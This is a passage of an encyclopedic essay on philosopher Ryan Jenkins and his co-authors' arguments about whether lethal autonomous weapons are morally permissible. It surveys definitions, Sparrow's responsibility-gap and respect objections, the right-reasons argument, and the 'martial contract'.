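# Ryan Jenkins on whether lethal autonomous weapons are permissible

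## Autonomous weapons and the dispute over them

Lethal autonomous weapons are machines that select and attack people without a human deciding on each attack. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo (Cal Poly), has written and spoken since 2014 about whether it is morally permissible for states to use them. He and his co-authors have argued in print that there is always a moral reason against using such weapons, but that other reasons can outweigh it. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) considered this reason strong but thought it could be outweighed, for instance if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

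### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Jenkins said on the podcast Flash Forward in 2021 that an autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that can "select and engage human ...". "Engage" means attack. "Select" is looser and need not mean that the machine deliberates or understands anything about the person it picks.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a human operator decides to fire, even if the operator is in Arizona and the aircraft is over Afghanistan. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, asks readers to imagine a drone that looks exactly like the American Reaper but has software that lets it search for a particular person or group and fire its missiles at them. That drone would be an autonomous weapon, even though its airframe and missiles are the same as the Reaper's.

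Jenkins mentioned a borderline case, a weapon that matches faces against a list and then passes the decision to a person. By his definition this is not autonomous, though the person may decide very little if they habitually approve whatever the software proposes. On the same podcast, the philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick recalled a 2003 incident in which an American Patriot air-defence system identified a British jet returning to Kuwait as an enemy missile. The decision involved people on the ground, but they believed the system, "with tragic consequences".

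The Phalanx, a gun that American and British warships carry to defend against incoming missiles, is harder to classify. According to Canellas and Haga, since the 1970s it has been able to search for, detect, track and engage fast-moving threats on its own, including missiles, ships, aircraft and helicopters. Horowitz explains that with guns of this class, a human operator normally identifies the incoming missiles or planes and fires at them. When more arrive than a person can deal with, the operator turns on an automatic mode in which the computer targets and fires. The operator keeps an override switch.

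Purves and colleagues considered the Phalanx in automatic mode the most notable sign, among weapons in wide use, that autonomous weapons were coming, but they did not think it was one yet. They had in mind a weapon that could make far more sophisticated decisions, which even its builders might not understand, but only within a narrow domain. It could not, for example, play chess or diagnose an illness. They added that their arguments would also apply to many less autonomous weapons. The Phalanx also fits Jenkins's 2021 definition poorly, since its main targets are missiles and someone stands by to stop it. The definition does not entirely exclude it, because it can also fire at helicopters, which have crews. Still, the Phalanx does not have to determine whether a given person is a soldier, and most of the moral argument is about that task.

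Other writers define autonomous weapons more broadly. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition, which Horowitz adopts in substance, covers any weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It does not mention human targets. The department's January 2023 directive also includes weapons that their operators can override. Heller (2023), who quotes that directive, counts the Phalanx as an autonomous weapon that has long been in defensive use. He agrees with the 2015 paper about what the gun does but not about whether to call it autonomous. The definition matters when people draft prohibitions, because a broad one covers equipment that, as Horowitz points out, countries have used for decades without opposition. Horowitz adds that if homing munitions "select" their targets, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

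Partly for this reason, it is difficult to say whether armies have already used autonomous weapons against people. In 2023, Heller found it unclear whether two types of attack drone, the Lancet and the Punisher, had ever operated fully autonomously, since a human normally supervises their targeting.

### The terms of the argument

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons before they come into use because it holds that letting a machine decide who lives or dies crosses a fundamental moral line. Defenders such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin expect machines to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* describes this standard as doing better than the average human soldier, rather than being morally perfect.

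Both camps appeal to the same two rules of war. One, discrimination, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so whoever fires must be able to tell a legitimate target from anyone else. A soldier or a machine that mistakes a man's camera for a rifle could kill someone it should have spared. Uniforms do not always show who may be attacked. Speaking to Conn (2017), in *Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Jenkins noted that a machine would also have to determine whether a person was actively contributing to hostilities, which is the language of international law.

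Proportionality concerns civilians whom an attack will kill without targeting them. It permits such deaths only when they are unavoidable in achieving some military gain and the gain outweighs them. Bombing a bridge that an armoured column is about to cross may be permissible even if a fisherman is sitting underneath, but levelling a crowded market to kill one sentry is not.

If present-day machines are bad at both tasks, that is a serious objection to using them, but a contingent one, because it would no longer apply if the technology or the circumstances improved. A better sensor could tell a camera from a rifle, or an army could send the machine only to places without civilians. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020) warn against underestimating such obstacles, but think that limiting where the weapons operate might overcome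 them fairly soon.

An in-principle objection to autonomous weapons would remain even if they worked perfectly. On the podcast, Jenkins described one such objection, that there is something dehumanising about being hunted down by a machine, as though war had become pest control. According to the philosopher John Danaher's blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser looked for objections of this sort because they thought the existing case against the weapons relied too much on defects that engineers might fix. They also thought that many of the familiar objections, if sound, would count equally against driverless cars, which hardly anyone wants to ban.

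An objection in principle need not amount to an absolute prohibition. It can be a pro tanto reason, which always counts for or against an act but can be outweighed by other reasons. An absolute prohibition holds whatever the reasons on the other side. Purves and colleagues use the example of a landmine. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, but a more sophisticated one might let a child pass and explode under a soldier. Their objection applies only to the sophisticated mine, because only that mine chooses whom to kill. But the sophisticated mine is also much better at discrimination, and anyone deciding between the two has to weigh that improvement against the objection. An absolute prohibition on machines that choose would rule out the sophisticated mine regardless of the improvement.

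They concede that this makes their own objection contingent too, in one limited sense, since circumstances determine whether it outweighs the reasons for deployment. But they think circumstances cannot remove the objection. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in the journal *Res Publica*, overlooks this distinction. It takes the three philosophers to hold that deploying the weapons is morally impermissible even when the machines decide as well as humans do. The 2015 paper's conclusion is weaker, namely that deployment could be wrong, all things considered, where nothing outweighs the reason against it.

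The last pair of terms concerns what counts in judging an act. Consequentialist reasoning judges an act by its outcome. Danaher illustrates this with invented numbers. A human soldier who has sound moral judgment but is slow and easily confused selects an inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine with no grasp of moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time. If everything else is equal, a consequentialist will send the machine.

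A deontological objection counts against an act even when the act has the best outcome. Skerker and colleagues apply this to war, where they take the best outcome to be one in which an army achieves its just cause with the fewest possible casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and its own people. An objection to autonomous weapons is deontological if it still applies when using them would bring about that outcome. In Danaher's example, someone might object that the machine wrongs the people it kills because it cannot understand what it is doing, and this objection would still apply despite the improvement from twenty to five.

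Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit that this usage is odd. Many philosophers consider discrimination and proportionality to be deontological constraints themselves, so that one may not target civilians even if doing so would shorten the war. The three instead treat both rules as goals for an army to achieve, and so they classify the worry that machines will shoot the wrong people as a worry about outcomes. This is convenient because it isolates the objections that would remain even if the machines shot accurately. They decline to say whether those objections should outweigh the lives that a machine might save.

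Jenkins has acknowledged that the prospect of saving civilian lives makes it harder to object to autonomous weapons in themselves. In the Conn interview, he imagined robots that do not get confused or vengeful, and do not go on a rampage when a comrade dies beside them, so that far fewer innocent people die. In that case, anyone who still thinks the weapons are bad in themselves must insist on using human soldiers while knowing that more civilians will die. He called this "an uncomfortable position to defend."

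### Jenkins's writings and talks

Ryan Jenkins is professor of philosophy and associate chair of his department at Cal Poly, according to his staff page. His fields include military ethics, the ethics of emerging technology and, within moral theory, consequentialism. An accurate killing machine is hardest to fault under consequentialism, and much of Jenkins's work on autonomous weapons examines objections that the theory rules out.

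With the help of PhilPeople, a database of philosophers' publications, one can put the main writings and talks in order:

- July 2014: *The Ethics of Killer Robots*, an article by Jenkins alone. The summary in E-IR's *Author profile* credits the weapons with clear advantages and calls the moral concerns powerful but "somewhat nebulous".
- 2015: the paper on moral judgment and acting for the right reasons, with Duncan Purves and Bradley Strawser.
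- 2016: *Robots and Respect*, with Purves. This is a reply to Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who had earlier argued that nobody could fairly bear responsibility for a machine's killings.
- 2016: *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, with Purves, on machines that make moral decisions generally.
- March 2017: the interview with Conn, in which the lawyer Matt Scherer also took part.
- April 2017: a panel on the ethics of autonomous weapons at the US Naval Academy in Annapolis.
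- 2017: *Averting the moral free-for-all of autonomous weapons*, an article in the *Fletcher Forum on World Affairs*, for which the staff page names no co-author.
- 2017: *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, a chapter with Brian Talbot and Purves. They argue that deontological requirements bind only moral agents, and that robots should therefore be consequentialists even if consequentialism is false.
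- 2020: the paper on the moral equality of combatants, with Michael Skerker and Purves.
- 2021: the *Flash Forward* interview.
- April 2023: a talk at the University of Notre Dame on emerging weapons technologies, which appears in Cal Poly's *Our invited talks and meetings*.
- 2025: a review, with co-authors, of recent literature on responsible AI in national defence.
- Undated: two teaching videos for Wireless Philosophy, *Should We Use Killer Robots to Fight Our Wars?* and *Do Drones Make War Too Easy?*

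Jenkins co-wrote the papers that carry the philosophical argument, those of 2015, 2016 and 2020, and Purves is a co-author of each. Their arguments can be attributed to every co-author, but it would be unsafe to treat each sentence as Jenkins's own conviction. The 2020 paper argues from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same permission to kill and the same liability to be killed. Its three co-authors write that only "some of the authors" think the doctrine morally correct. In a footnote they disclose that one of them, whom they do not name, finds death by robot no more repugnant than death at the hands of a terrorist, although the paper sets out to explain that repugnance. Speaking for himself on Flash Forward a year later, Jenkins reported a profound unease about autonomous weapons and said that he had not yet reached a firm conclusion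 about what justified it.

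## The 2015 argument that machines cannot kill for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues raised two objections to autonomous weapons, that machines cannot exercise moral judgment and that they cannot kill for the right reasons. Before raising these, the three philosophers addressed a more famous objection, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such a weapon did.

### Sparrow's responsibility argument

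The famous objection comes chiefly from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, under the control of a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom to charge when there is no pilot. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser summarised his argument roughly as follows:

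1. It is wrong to wage war unless someone can fairly bear moral responsibility for the enemy soldiers we kill.
2. Neither the programmer nor the commanding officer can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
3. The weapon cannot bear it either.
4. There are no other plausible candidates.
5. So nobody can fairly bear responsibility for those deaths.
6. So it is wrong to wage war with autonomous weapons.

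Step 5 describes what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Sparrow defends step 1 as a matter of respect. The least we owe our enemies, he writes, is that "someone should accept responsibility for their deaths". For step 2, he points out that the programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and that a machine that learns will make choices nobody predicted. The commanding officer sent the weapon out but did not pick its targets. Step 3 depends on a link between responsibility and punishment. We can switch a machine off or frustrate its goals, but Sparrow doubts that it would suffer in a way we would regret if it turned out to be innocent. If engineers built a machine that could suffer like that, there would be little point in sending it to war in place of a soldier.

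Purves and his co-authors replied that the argument loses its force if the machine makes no mistakes. Skerker and colleagues restate the reply by asking why it matters that nobody would be to blame for a weapon's errors if it never makes any. The reply works well against the story of the surrendering column, which depends on a wrongful killing, but less well against step 1, which requires that someone be responsible for every enemy death, including the lawful ones. Sparrow could say that nobody is responsible for those lawful deaths even if the machine is flawless.

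A note in the 2015 paper describes the reverse problem. If machines were exactly as reliable as soldiers, there would be nobody to praise when a machine did something admirable. The authors call this a "merit gap" and find it much less worrying than a responsibility gap. They wonder whether this is because we treat praise and blame differently, or because we are inconsistent about how much agency we attribute to machines.

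The no-mistakes reply also has a practical limit. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* accepts that robots that never erred would give us no mistakes to worry about, but takes it as certain that real ones will sometimes err. It responds by denying step 3. Engineers could give a robot "machine guilt", an internal state that registers a wrong and makes the robot revise how it represents such situations when people blame it. The article argues that such a robot could deserve blame even if it felt no pain. A flawless machine was a reasonable test case for philosophers who wanted objections that would survive perfect engineering, but an army has to decide whether to buy weapons that will sometimes err.

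Other critics deny that there is a gap even then. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, repeats an argument he made in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018). He argues that if the weapon really makes decisions, it is responsible for them, and if it does not, the people who designed and used it are responsible. This does not adequately answer Sparrow, whose machine is meant to fall between these cases, because it decides enough that the commander did not choose the target but is not a full moral agent.

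Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think responsibility is the wrong question. They compare the weapons to other engineered products, such as a bridge. If engineers rightly built it to withstand a five-hundred-year storm and a thousand-year storm destroys it, nobody is to blame. Similarly, it could be that nobody is to blame for a robot's killings, provided the robot endangers civilians less than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as technology allows. The article in The Gradient objects that we would not reason this way about soldiers. If a better-trained battalion endangered fewer civilians and one of its members committed a war crime, we would still ask whether that soldier deserved punishment.

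### Moral judgment and rules

The first objection that Purves and colleagues make on their own account concerns whether moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that a set of rules could capture it completely:

1. A computer can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So a computer cannot exercise moral judgment.

A weapon programmed never to fire at unarmed people will spare a farmer, but it will also spare an unarmed spotter who is directing artillery by radio. If its programmers add an exception for people with radios, it will shoot a medic who is calling for a helicopter. The philosopher John McDowell, on whom the paper relies, held that applying a moral code mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, however subtle the code is. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgment works by general principles at all.

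The three philosophers found support even among writers who believe in moral principles. John Stuart Mill thought that rules of conduct always need exceptions. W. D. Ross listed several basic duties but thought that when they conflict, a person can only study the situation and form an opinion about which duty matters more. A machine that stored Ross's whole list would still have no way to form that opinion.

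The authors did not settle what moral judgment requires. It might require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and verdicts on particular cases until they fit together. The authors thought a computer could have none of these. They cited Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that formal rules could not reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions.

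Step 1 is less plausible now than it was in 2015. In *Should we stop killer robots*, Danaher pointed out that programmers don't need to write down any moral principles if a machine can infer its own from a large set of examples. The article in The Gradient adapts a proposal for driverless cars to show how this might work for weapons. Engineers would train a neural network on recordings and simulations of battles, and people would score the possible actions as more or less morally correct, without anyone having to state the principle behind the scores.

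The 2015 paper answers the complaint that its claims might be false, and so contingent after all, by saying that if they are true, they hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". This explains why the paper's objection to autonomous weapons would count as one of principle, but it gives no reason to believe step 1.

Jenkins and Purves softened this position in a note to *Robots and Respect* (2016), their reply to a later article by Sparrow. They call recent advances in machine learning "nothing short of staggering" and say that these have made concerns about machine "understanding" moot. Their examples are AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system. Such machines can outperform people whether or not they understand what they are doing.

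Yet in their 2020 paper with Skerker, they again treat a machine's failure to understand the value of human life as a moral problem. The two papers are consistent only if understanding this value can be unnecessary for choosing targets well but still affect whether a killing wrongs the person who dies.

### Three kinds of mistake

The 2015 paper had already conceded that a machine without moral judgment might choose its targets better than a soldier. It distinguishes empirical, moral and practical mistakes. For example, if an enemy soldier raises his hands to surrender, a weapon that fails to detect this makes an empirical mistake. A weapon that detects it but attacks him anyway because it gives surrender no weight makes a moral mistake. A weapon that correctly decides to hold its fire but stops half a second too late makes a practical mistake.

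Purves and colleagues expected machines to make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do. Machines do not get tired, bored, hungry or angry, and they can process more information and react almost instantly. The codifiability objection gives us reason to expect machines to make moral mistakes, but these may be few compared with the mistakes a frightened soldier makes in poor light.

Commanders could also reduce the moral mistakes. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes the philosopher Burri, who argues that the weapons need not be capable of sophisticated moral deliberation, as long as a conscientious officer sends them only where they can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. In an empty desert, for example, recognising an enemy tank might be enough.

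If all this is right, the codifiability objection cannot show that machines would do worse overall. The three philosophers therefore needed an objection that applies even when a machine attacks the right person at the right moment.

### The sociopath and the racist

Their second objection can be set out in five steps:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
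2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, either a belief together with a desire or an attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such mental states.
4. So a machine cannot kill for the right reasons.
5. So there is a strong pro tanto reason against letting machines decide whom to kill.

If a soldier shoots a man because he is raising his rifle to kill her comrade, her reason is the danger to her comrade. A weapon might also fire in response to the raised rifle, but on this account the rifle would only trigger the shot and would not be the weapon's reason for firing. The 2015 paper notes that this contradicts Sparrow, who had assumed that sophisticated machines would have beliefs, desires and values of some sort.

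Step 1 extends an old requirement of just war theory. A state that goes to war needs a right intention as well as a just cause, so it may not use an invasion as a pretext for seizing its neighbour's oil. Augustine and Aquinas were also concerned with the intentions of individual soldiers, and the 2015 paper follows them. In an example the paper borrows to show why intentions matter, giving Mary flowers is generous if the aim is to cheer her up but spiteful if the aim is to make her boyfriend jealous.

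The paper's main test case is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in hurting people but does not regard the harm as a reason not to do it. His country is defending itself against an invasion, so its cause is just. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers. He respects discrimination and proportionality, though not for moral reasons. According to the paper, if it troubles us that an army would use this man, it should trouble us equally that an army would use a machine, which is indifferent in the same way. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the case in full before criticising it.

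The racist soldier also fights in a just war and obeys the rules, but he kills the invaders because he hates their ethnic group. Here too, everyone he kills is a legitimate target, and yet something seems badly wrong.

A critic could accept both reactions but say that they concern the men's characters, not their acts. A critic could also say that right intention is a requirement on governments, since soldiers act in an official capacity. Purves and colleagues reply to the second objection that we care about a police officer's intentions even when she is on duty. They also imagine a government that deliberately deploys racists. The soldiers' motives would then be part of public policy, just as the use of autonomous weapons would be. They admit that some sociopaths will get through any army's screening, but they see an important difference between expecting a few and choosing to send large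 numbers.

Dombrovszki thinks it is enough for the commanders who give the orders to have the right intention, because in an army they bear the responsibility. He adds that the machines resemble sociopaths by design, since armies want machines that follow directions precisely and have no moral sense. His point about commanders has some force, because nobody asks whether a rifle has good intentions. His point about design is weaker, because an army might want sociopaths for the same reason, and that would not make it right to recruit them.

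The difference between the two soldiers causes more trouble, because the sociopath lacks the right reasons while the racist has wrong ones. Skerker and colleagues concede that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. They say the objection's success depends on how we interpret the requirement. The sociopath and the machine both fail if soldiers must have the right reasons, but only the racist fails if soldiers must merely avoid the wrong ones. The objection's success also depends on the motives of actual soldiers. If most of them kill from evil motives, a concern with avoiding such motives would lead us to welcome the machines.

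*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary troops who are likely, but not certain, to act for the right one. On this view, considering reasons alone, human troops would be preferable only if they were ideal. This seems too demanding. If 99 soldiers in 100 fought to protect their neighbours and one fought from hatred, replacing them all with machines that fought for no reason would not obviously be an improvement. But the paper does expose a weakness in the 2015 argument, which compares the machine with a well-motivated soldier without establishing how common such soldiers are.

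### Landmines and driverless cars

The right-reasons objection applies however well the machine works. Purves and colleagues therefore accept that a landmine that can tell a soldier from a child is in one respect morally worse than an ordinary mine that kills them both. Many people will find that absurd, though it is easier to accept if one remembers that the objection is only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it.

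The authors suggest that the machines might have to be "significantly morally better" than soldiers to outweigh the objection, but they do not say how many more lives the machines would have to save. A defence ministry that accepted the whole argument would still not know whether to deploy a weapon that killed a tenth fewer civilians than soldiers would.

Driverless cars are a harder case because the authors did not want to condemn them. They noted that by 2014 Google's cars had driven over 700,000 miles on public roads without an accident, a distance over which they would expect a human driver to have about two and a half. The cars did better because they made fewer empirical and practical mistakes, and the authors expect autonomous weapons to have the same advantage. A car may also have to decide whether to hit one pedestrian or swerve into another, and it grasps moral reasons no better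 than a weapon does.

The paper offers two differences between driverless cars and autonomous weapons. The cars exist to carry people safely, whereas the weapons exist to kill, and the cars would rarely make lethal decisions. If neither difference justifies treating them differently, the authors are prepared to say that any machine making life-and-death decisions should have to meet a high standard, and that perhaps none could.

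Dombrovszki rejects both differences. He argues that weapons in a just war can also serve to protect civilians and bring peace sooner, and that the comparison of frequency should count only accidental killings of non-combatants, since enemy combatants are legitimate targets. His point about purpose is reasonable, but his point about frequency overlooks that the sociopath kills only legitimate targets, and that his case is meant to show that those killings are troubling too. Rarity helps to explain why the objection might be weaker for cars, but not why it would disappear.

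### Machines that are not agents

So far the argument has assumed that the machine has no conscious mind. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016), Jenkins and Purves also consider a machine that has one. A machine without consciousness will lack capacities such as empathy, which seem indispensable to human moral decisions. A conscious machine might have them, but it might also have moral standing, and it would be troubling to create such a being to do our bidding. They conclude that we will face serious difficulties in programming either kind of machine to make moral decisions reliably. This outlook is more cautious than the one in their note on AlphaGo from the same year, though a difficult task can still be likely to succeed.

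The 2015 paper also raised the awkward possibility that if a machine became an excellent moral agent, we would be obliged to let it make all our moral decisions. Or perhaps we should pity it, as we might pity Multivac, the computer in an Isaac Asimov story that is so burdened by humanity's troubles that it arranges its own destruction.

*When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), a chapter Jenkins wrote with Brian Talbot, returns to machines without consciousness. According to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book that contains it, the chapter starts from the claim that robots are not really moral agents. If deontological requirements apply only to agents, a robot's actions can be judged only by their outcomes. Many people think that a soldier may not kill one innocent person to save five. A robot that did so would violate no duty, just as an avalanche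 violates none when it buries a village. In this sense, robots should be consequentialists even if consequentialism is false.

The people who build and deploy the robots, however, are agents and still have duties. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that it is sometimes wrong to create a robot that behaves as a consequentialist would, even though that is how robots should behave. An engineer who programs a machine to kill one innocent person and save five has knowingly arranged that person's death. They also argue that people who are uncertain about morality may be permitted, and sometimes obliged, to build robots that follow a moral view they think is false.

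If the 2017 chapter is correct, a machine that kills for no reason has not violated the requirement to kill only for the right reasons, because that requirement is itself deontological. Any wrong must then lie with the people who gave the decision to something that could not have reasons, just as our complaint about an army of sociopaths would be against the government that recruited them.

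## Respect for enemy soldiers and the comparison with drones

People who give a machine the decision to kill may also wrong the soldiers it kills. But armies already kill from afar with drones and cruise missiles, and most people accept those weapons. Anyone who objects on the target's behalf therefore has to identify a feature of autonomous weapons that drones and missiles lack. Heyns (2017) suggested that a human using an armed drone can be physically absent from the killing, while a human using an autonomous weapon can be "psychologically" absent too, because nobody decides at the time whether to fire. Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves disagreed in 2016 about whether this kind of absence wrongs anyone.

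### Sparrow's argument from Nagel

Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) concedes that autonomous weapons might distinguish military targets even more reliably than people do where there are few civilians, such as under the sea or in air-to-air combat. Sparrow asks whether anything would still be wrong with using them. He draws on Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre", which tries to explain why some ways of fighting are forbidden even when they would bring victory sooner.

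Nagel argued that anything we deliberately do to someone, even in war, must address that person as a subject and express "an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". A rifleman who shoots a machine-gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing. If he shot the gunner's children to make him surrender, he would be treating them as a means of putting pressure on him. Sparrow describes Nagel's requirement as an interpersonal relationship between attacker and target. This relationship can exist even when the attacker kills the target, as long as he acknowledges whatever makes the target liable to attack. An attacker who stops to ask whether a man might be a civilian has already acknowledged the man's humanity.

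Sparrow writes that when an autonomous weapon picks a target, in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target lives or dies, and that this seems profoundly disrespectful.

He saw the difficulty himself. The argument treats the machine as the killer, but if the machine is only a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and the relationship that matters is between the officer and the people killed. The officer does not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When a soldier lays a mine, its victims are not yet determined. If it is possible to respect enemy soldiers while using these weapons, it is hard to see why it should be impossible while using an autonomous one.

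Sparrow replied that the more people praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions on its own, the harder it is to see it as merely carrying out the officer's intention. But he accepted that some planned weapons will have no agency at all, and for those he based his argument on social convention. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime because it expresses disrespect, even though the dead soldier doesn't suffer, and what counts as mutilation varies between societies. Sparrow took an opinion survey as evidence that most people think sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. If so, the officer does have a relationship with the target, but a disrespectful one.

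### Jenkins and Purves on accepted weapons

In a reply with the same main title, Jenkins and Purves argued that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. According to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* (2022), their point is that if respect requires someone to actively recognise the target's humanity, then cruise missiles and ordinary artillery also fail to show it. A gun crew shelling a ridge ten miles away, for example, may know only a grid reference.

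The comparison is weaker for drones. A drone pilot may watch a man for hours before firing and can acknowledge everything about him that Nagel thinks relevant. But Jenkins and Purves need only one accepted weapon that lacks the supposed relationship, and artillery seems to be one. Sharkey (2018) likewise concluded that autonomous weapons are not unique in offending against human dignity, though they do so in several ways, and advised opponents of these weapons not to rely on dignity alone. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on any feature that all autonomous weapons share, that nothing else has, and that always conflicts with dignity.

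One could accept the comparison and condemn artillery too, which Brand (2023) is willing to consider in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*. He reports that Jenkins and Purves thought war would become far deadlier if armies had to fight at close quarters. He cites in response a Canadian-led UN study that attributes lower casualties mainly to smaller-scale fighting and better healthcare, not to long-range artillery. Brand's position is consistent, but it would not explain why people who accept artillery are repelled by killer robots.

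Jenkins and Purves granted that "public aversion to a technology counts against its adoption", but they did not think ethicists should let public opinion settle the matter without a sound moral distinction behind it. The 2022 article on revulsion argues that this is too dismissive. It gives the example of a nation that believes copper contaminates the soul and asks its enemy not to use copper in ammunition. If other ammunition works equally well, the enemy has some reason to comply, even if the belief is a superstition. But this reason is weak, and it would be outweighed if copper ammunition could end the war with much less suffering.

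The article also questions how widespread the revulsion is. In the 2013 survey that Sparrow used, 39 per cent of respondents strongly opposed autonomous weapons and 16 per cent somewhat opposed them, but the survey did not record their reasons. Human Rights Watch asked opponents for their reasons in 2021, and about two-thirds said that the weapons would cross a moral line. That is roughly 40 per cent of everyone surveyed, a large share but hardly enough to show a settled convention.

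### The raid

Jenkins and Purves also argued that respect can count in favour of the machines. They consider a case where sending soldiers would be permissible, but machines could be expected to kill fewer civilians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers raiding an enemy command post in a village would destroy it and kill ten civilians, and that the military gain is large enough to make the raid permissible. Machines would destroy the post just as surely and kill four. Jenkins and Purves hold that sending the machines is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect.

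They argue partly that sparing people is itself a way to respect their dignity, and that six more villagers survive if the machines are sent. They also appeal to Nagel, who objected to attacking an enemy through the lives of his countrymen instead of aiming at his military capacity. Skerker and colleagues later restated the point, saying that an army that avoided civilian casualties completely could not be accused of violating this requirement.

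The raid does not quite fit that description, since the machines still kill four people and the soldiers would not be aiming at the ten. Nagel's rule about where to aim therefore favours neither plan, and the case for the machines rests on the six lives they would save. Sparrow could say that this argument is about outcomes, even though it is phrased in terms of respect.

Sparrow had discussed a related argument, that civilians under attack might prefer the machines. He thought such consent was close to coerced, because the attacking army created both of the dangers they must choose between. That is a good reason not to treat their preference as permission for the attack, but it doesn't give the army a reason to choose the greater danger.

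Sparrow also argued that we can reasonably expect a soldier never to kill a civilian deliberately or negligently, even if soldiers often fail, whereas we can expect only a rate of error from a machine. In a note, Jenkins and Purves answer that our inability to make demands of a machine matters only if it leaves nobody responsible, which is an older problem. They add that this inability might even count in favour of machines. Robillard and Strawser had argued that societies exploit soldiers, who are in a vulnerable position, by shifting moral responsibility onto them, and replacing soldiers with machines could end this.

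### Weapons that are evil in themselves

Sparrow responded in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) that some weapons are *mala in se*, evil in themselves. According to Skerker and colleagues, he thought it a mistake to consider only the civilians whom the machines spare. The machines target the enemy soldiers in the command post, and a weapon can be evil in itself because it fails to acknowledge those soldiers' humanity.

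Jenkins did not base the category of evil weapons on the usual ground, that certain weapons cannot discriminate between soldiers and civilians. Even anti-personnel mines can be used with discrimination if an army puts them in a marked and fenced field where no civilian will walk. And if a failure to discriminate explained what was wrong with these weapons, the category would be redundant. He also doubted that suffering explained it, because accepted weapons cause so much suffering too.

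In a note to his rejoinder, Sparrow softens the phrase "evil in themselves". He admits that only the most hardline deontologists would refuse to use such a weapon however many lives were at stake, and suggests it is more precise to call its use "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". He could therefore allow the machines into the village in an extreme enough case and still insist that something terrible had been done there. This is closer than it first appears to the view Jenkins and his co-authors defended in 2015, that there is a strong but outweighable reason not to use autonomous weapons. According to the Ethics & International Affairs summary in *The Ethics of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), Sparrow traced many of the objections to a deeper disagreement about whether the concept of an evil weapon is useful.

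Skerker, Purves and Jenkins were not convinced by the rejoinder. They replied that poison gas, napalm and starvation are cruel and cause gratuitous suffering, while autonomous weapons need not be cruel or cause such suffering. They also suspected that Sparrow had missed the force of Nagel's argument, which concerns the person attacked more than the attacker. An army respects a person in Nagel's sense if it attacks him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not for his ethnicity or for being in a certain area. A sophisticated machine could select its targets on that basis. The three still agreed with Sparrow that a machine's inability to acknowledge its target's humanity is a moral problem, but they thought he had not identified the source of the problem.

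### What soldiers give up, and to whom

Their own argument starts from what makes it permissible for soldiers to kill each other at all:

1. A soldier, like anyone else, has a right that others not kill him.
2. By enlisting, he gives up this right to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war.
3. A person can give up such a right only to someone capable of bearing duties.
4. A machine cannot bear duties, because it cannot understand the value of a human life.
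5. So soldiers have not given up this right to machines.
6. An officer's permission to attack does not include permission to pass the attack to something that could not receive that permission itself.
7. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers wrongs them.

Jenkins and his co-authors explain step 2 by comparing armies with the police. We have a duty to support just institutions because they protect people's rights, and this involves giving up certain claims against the people who work in them. A police officer with proper grounds can arrest someone without wronging him, and a tourist owes the same cooperation to the police abroad. In war, the duty extends to foreign armies, which protect their own populations. Soldiers on each side therefore give up their claim against being attacked by the other side and gain permission to attack it. Jenkins and his co-authors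 call this a "martial contract", by which they mean a model of what voluntary enlistment commits a person to, not a document anyone signs. The soldier keeps his claim against everyone else, so an ordinary civilian who shot him would normally wrong him. An enemy soldier who killed him in a needlessly painful way would also wrong him.

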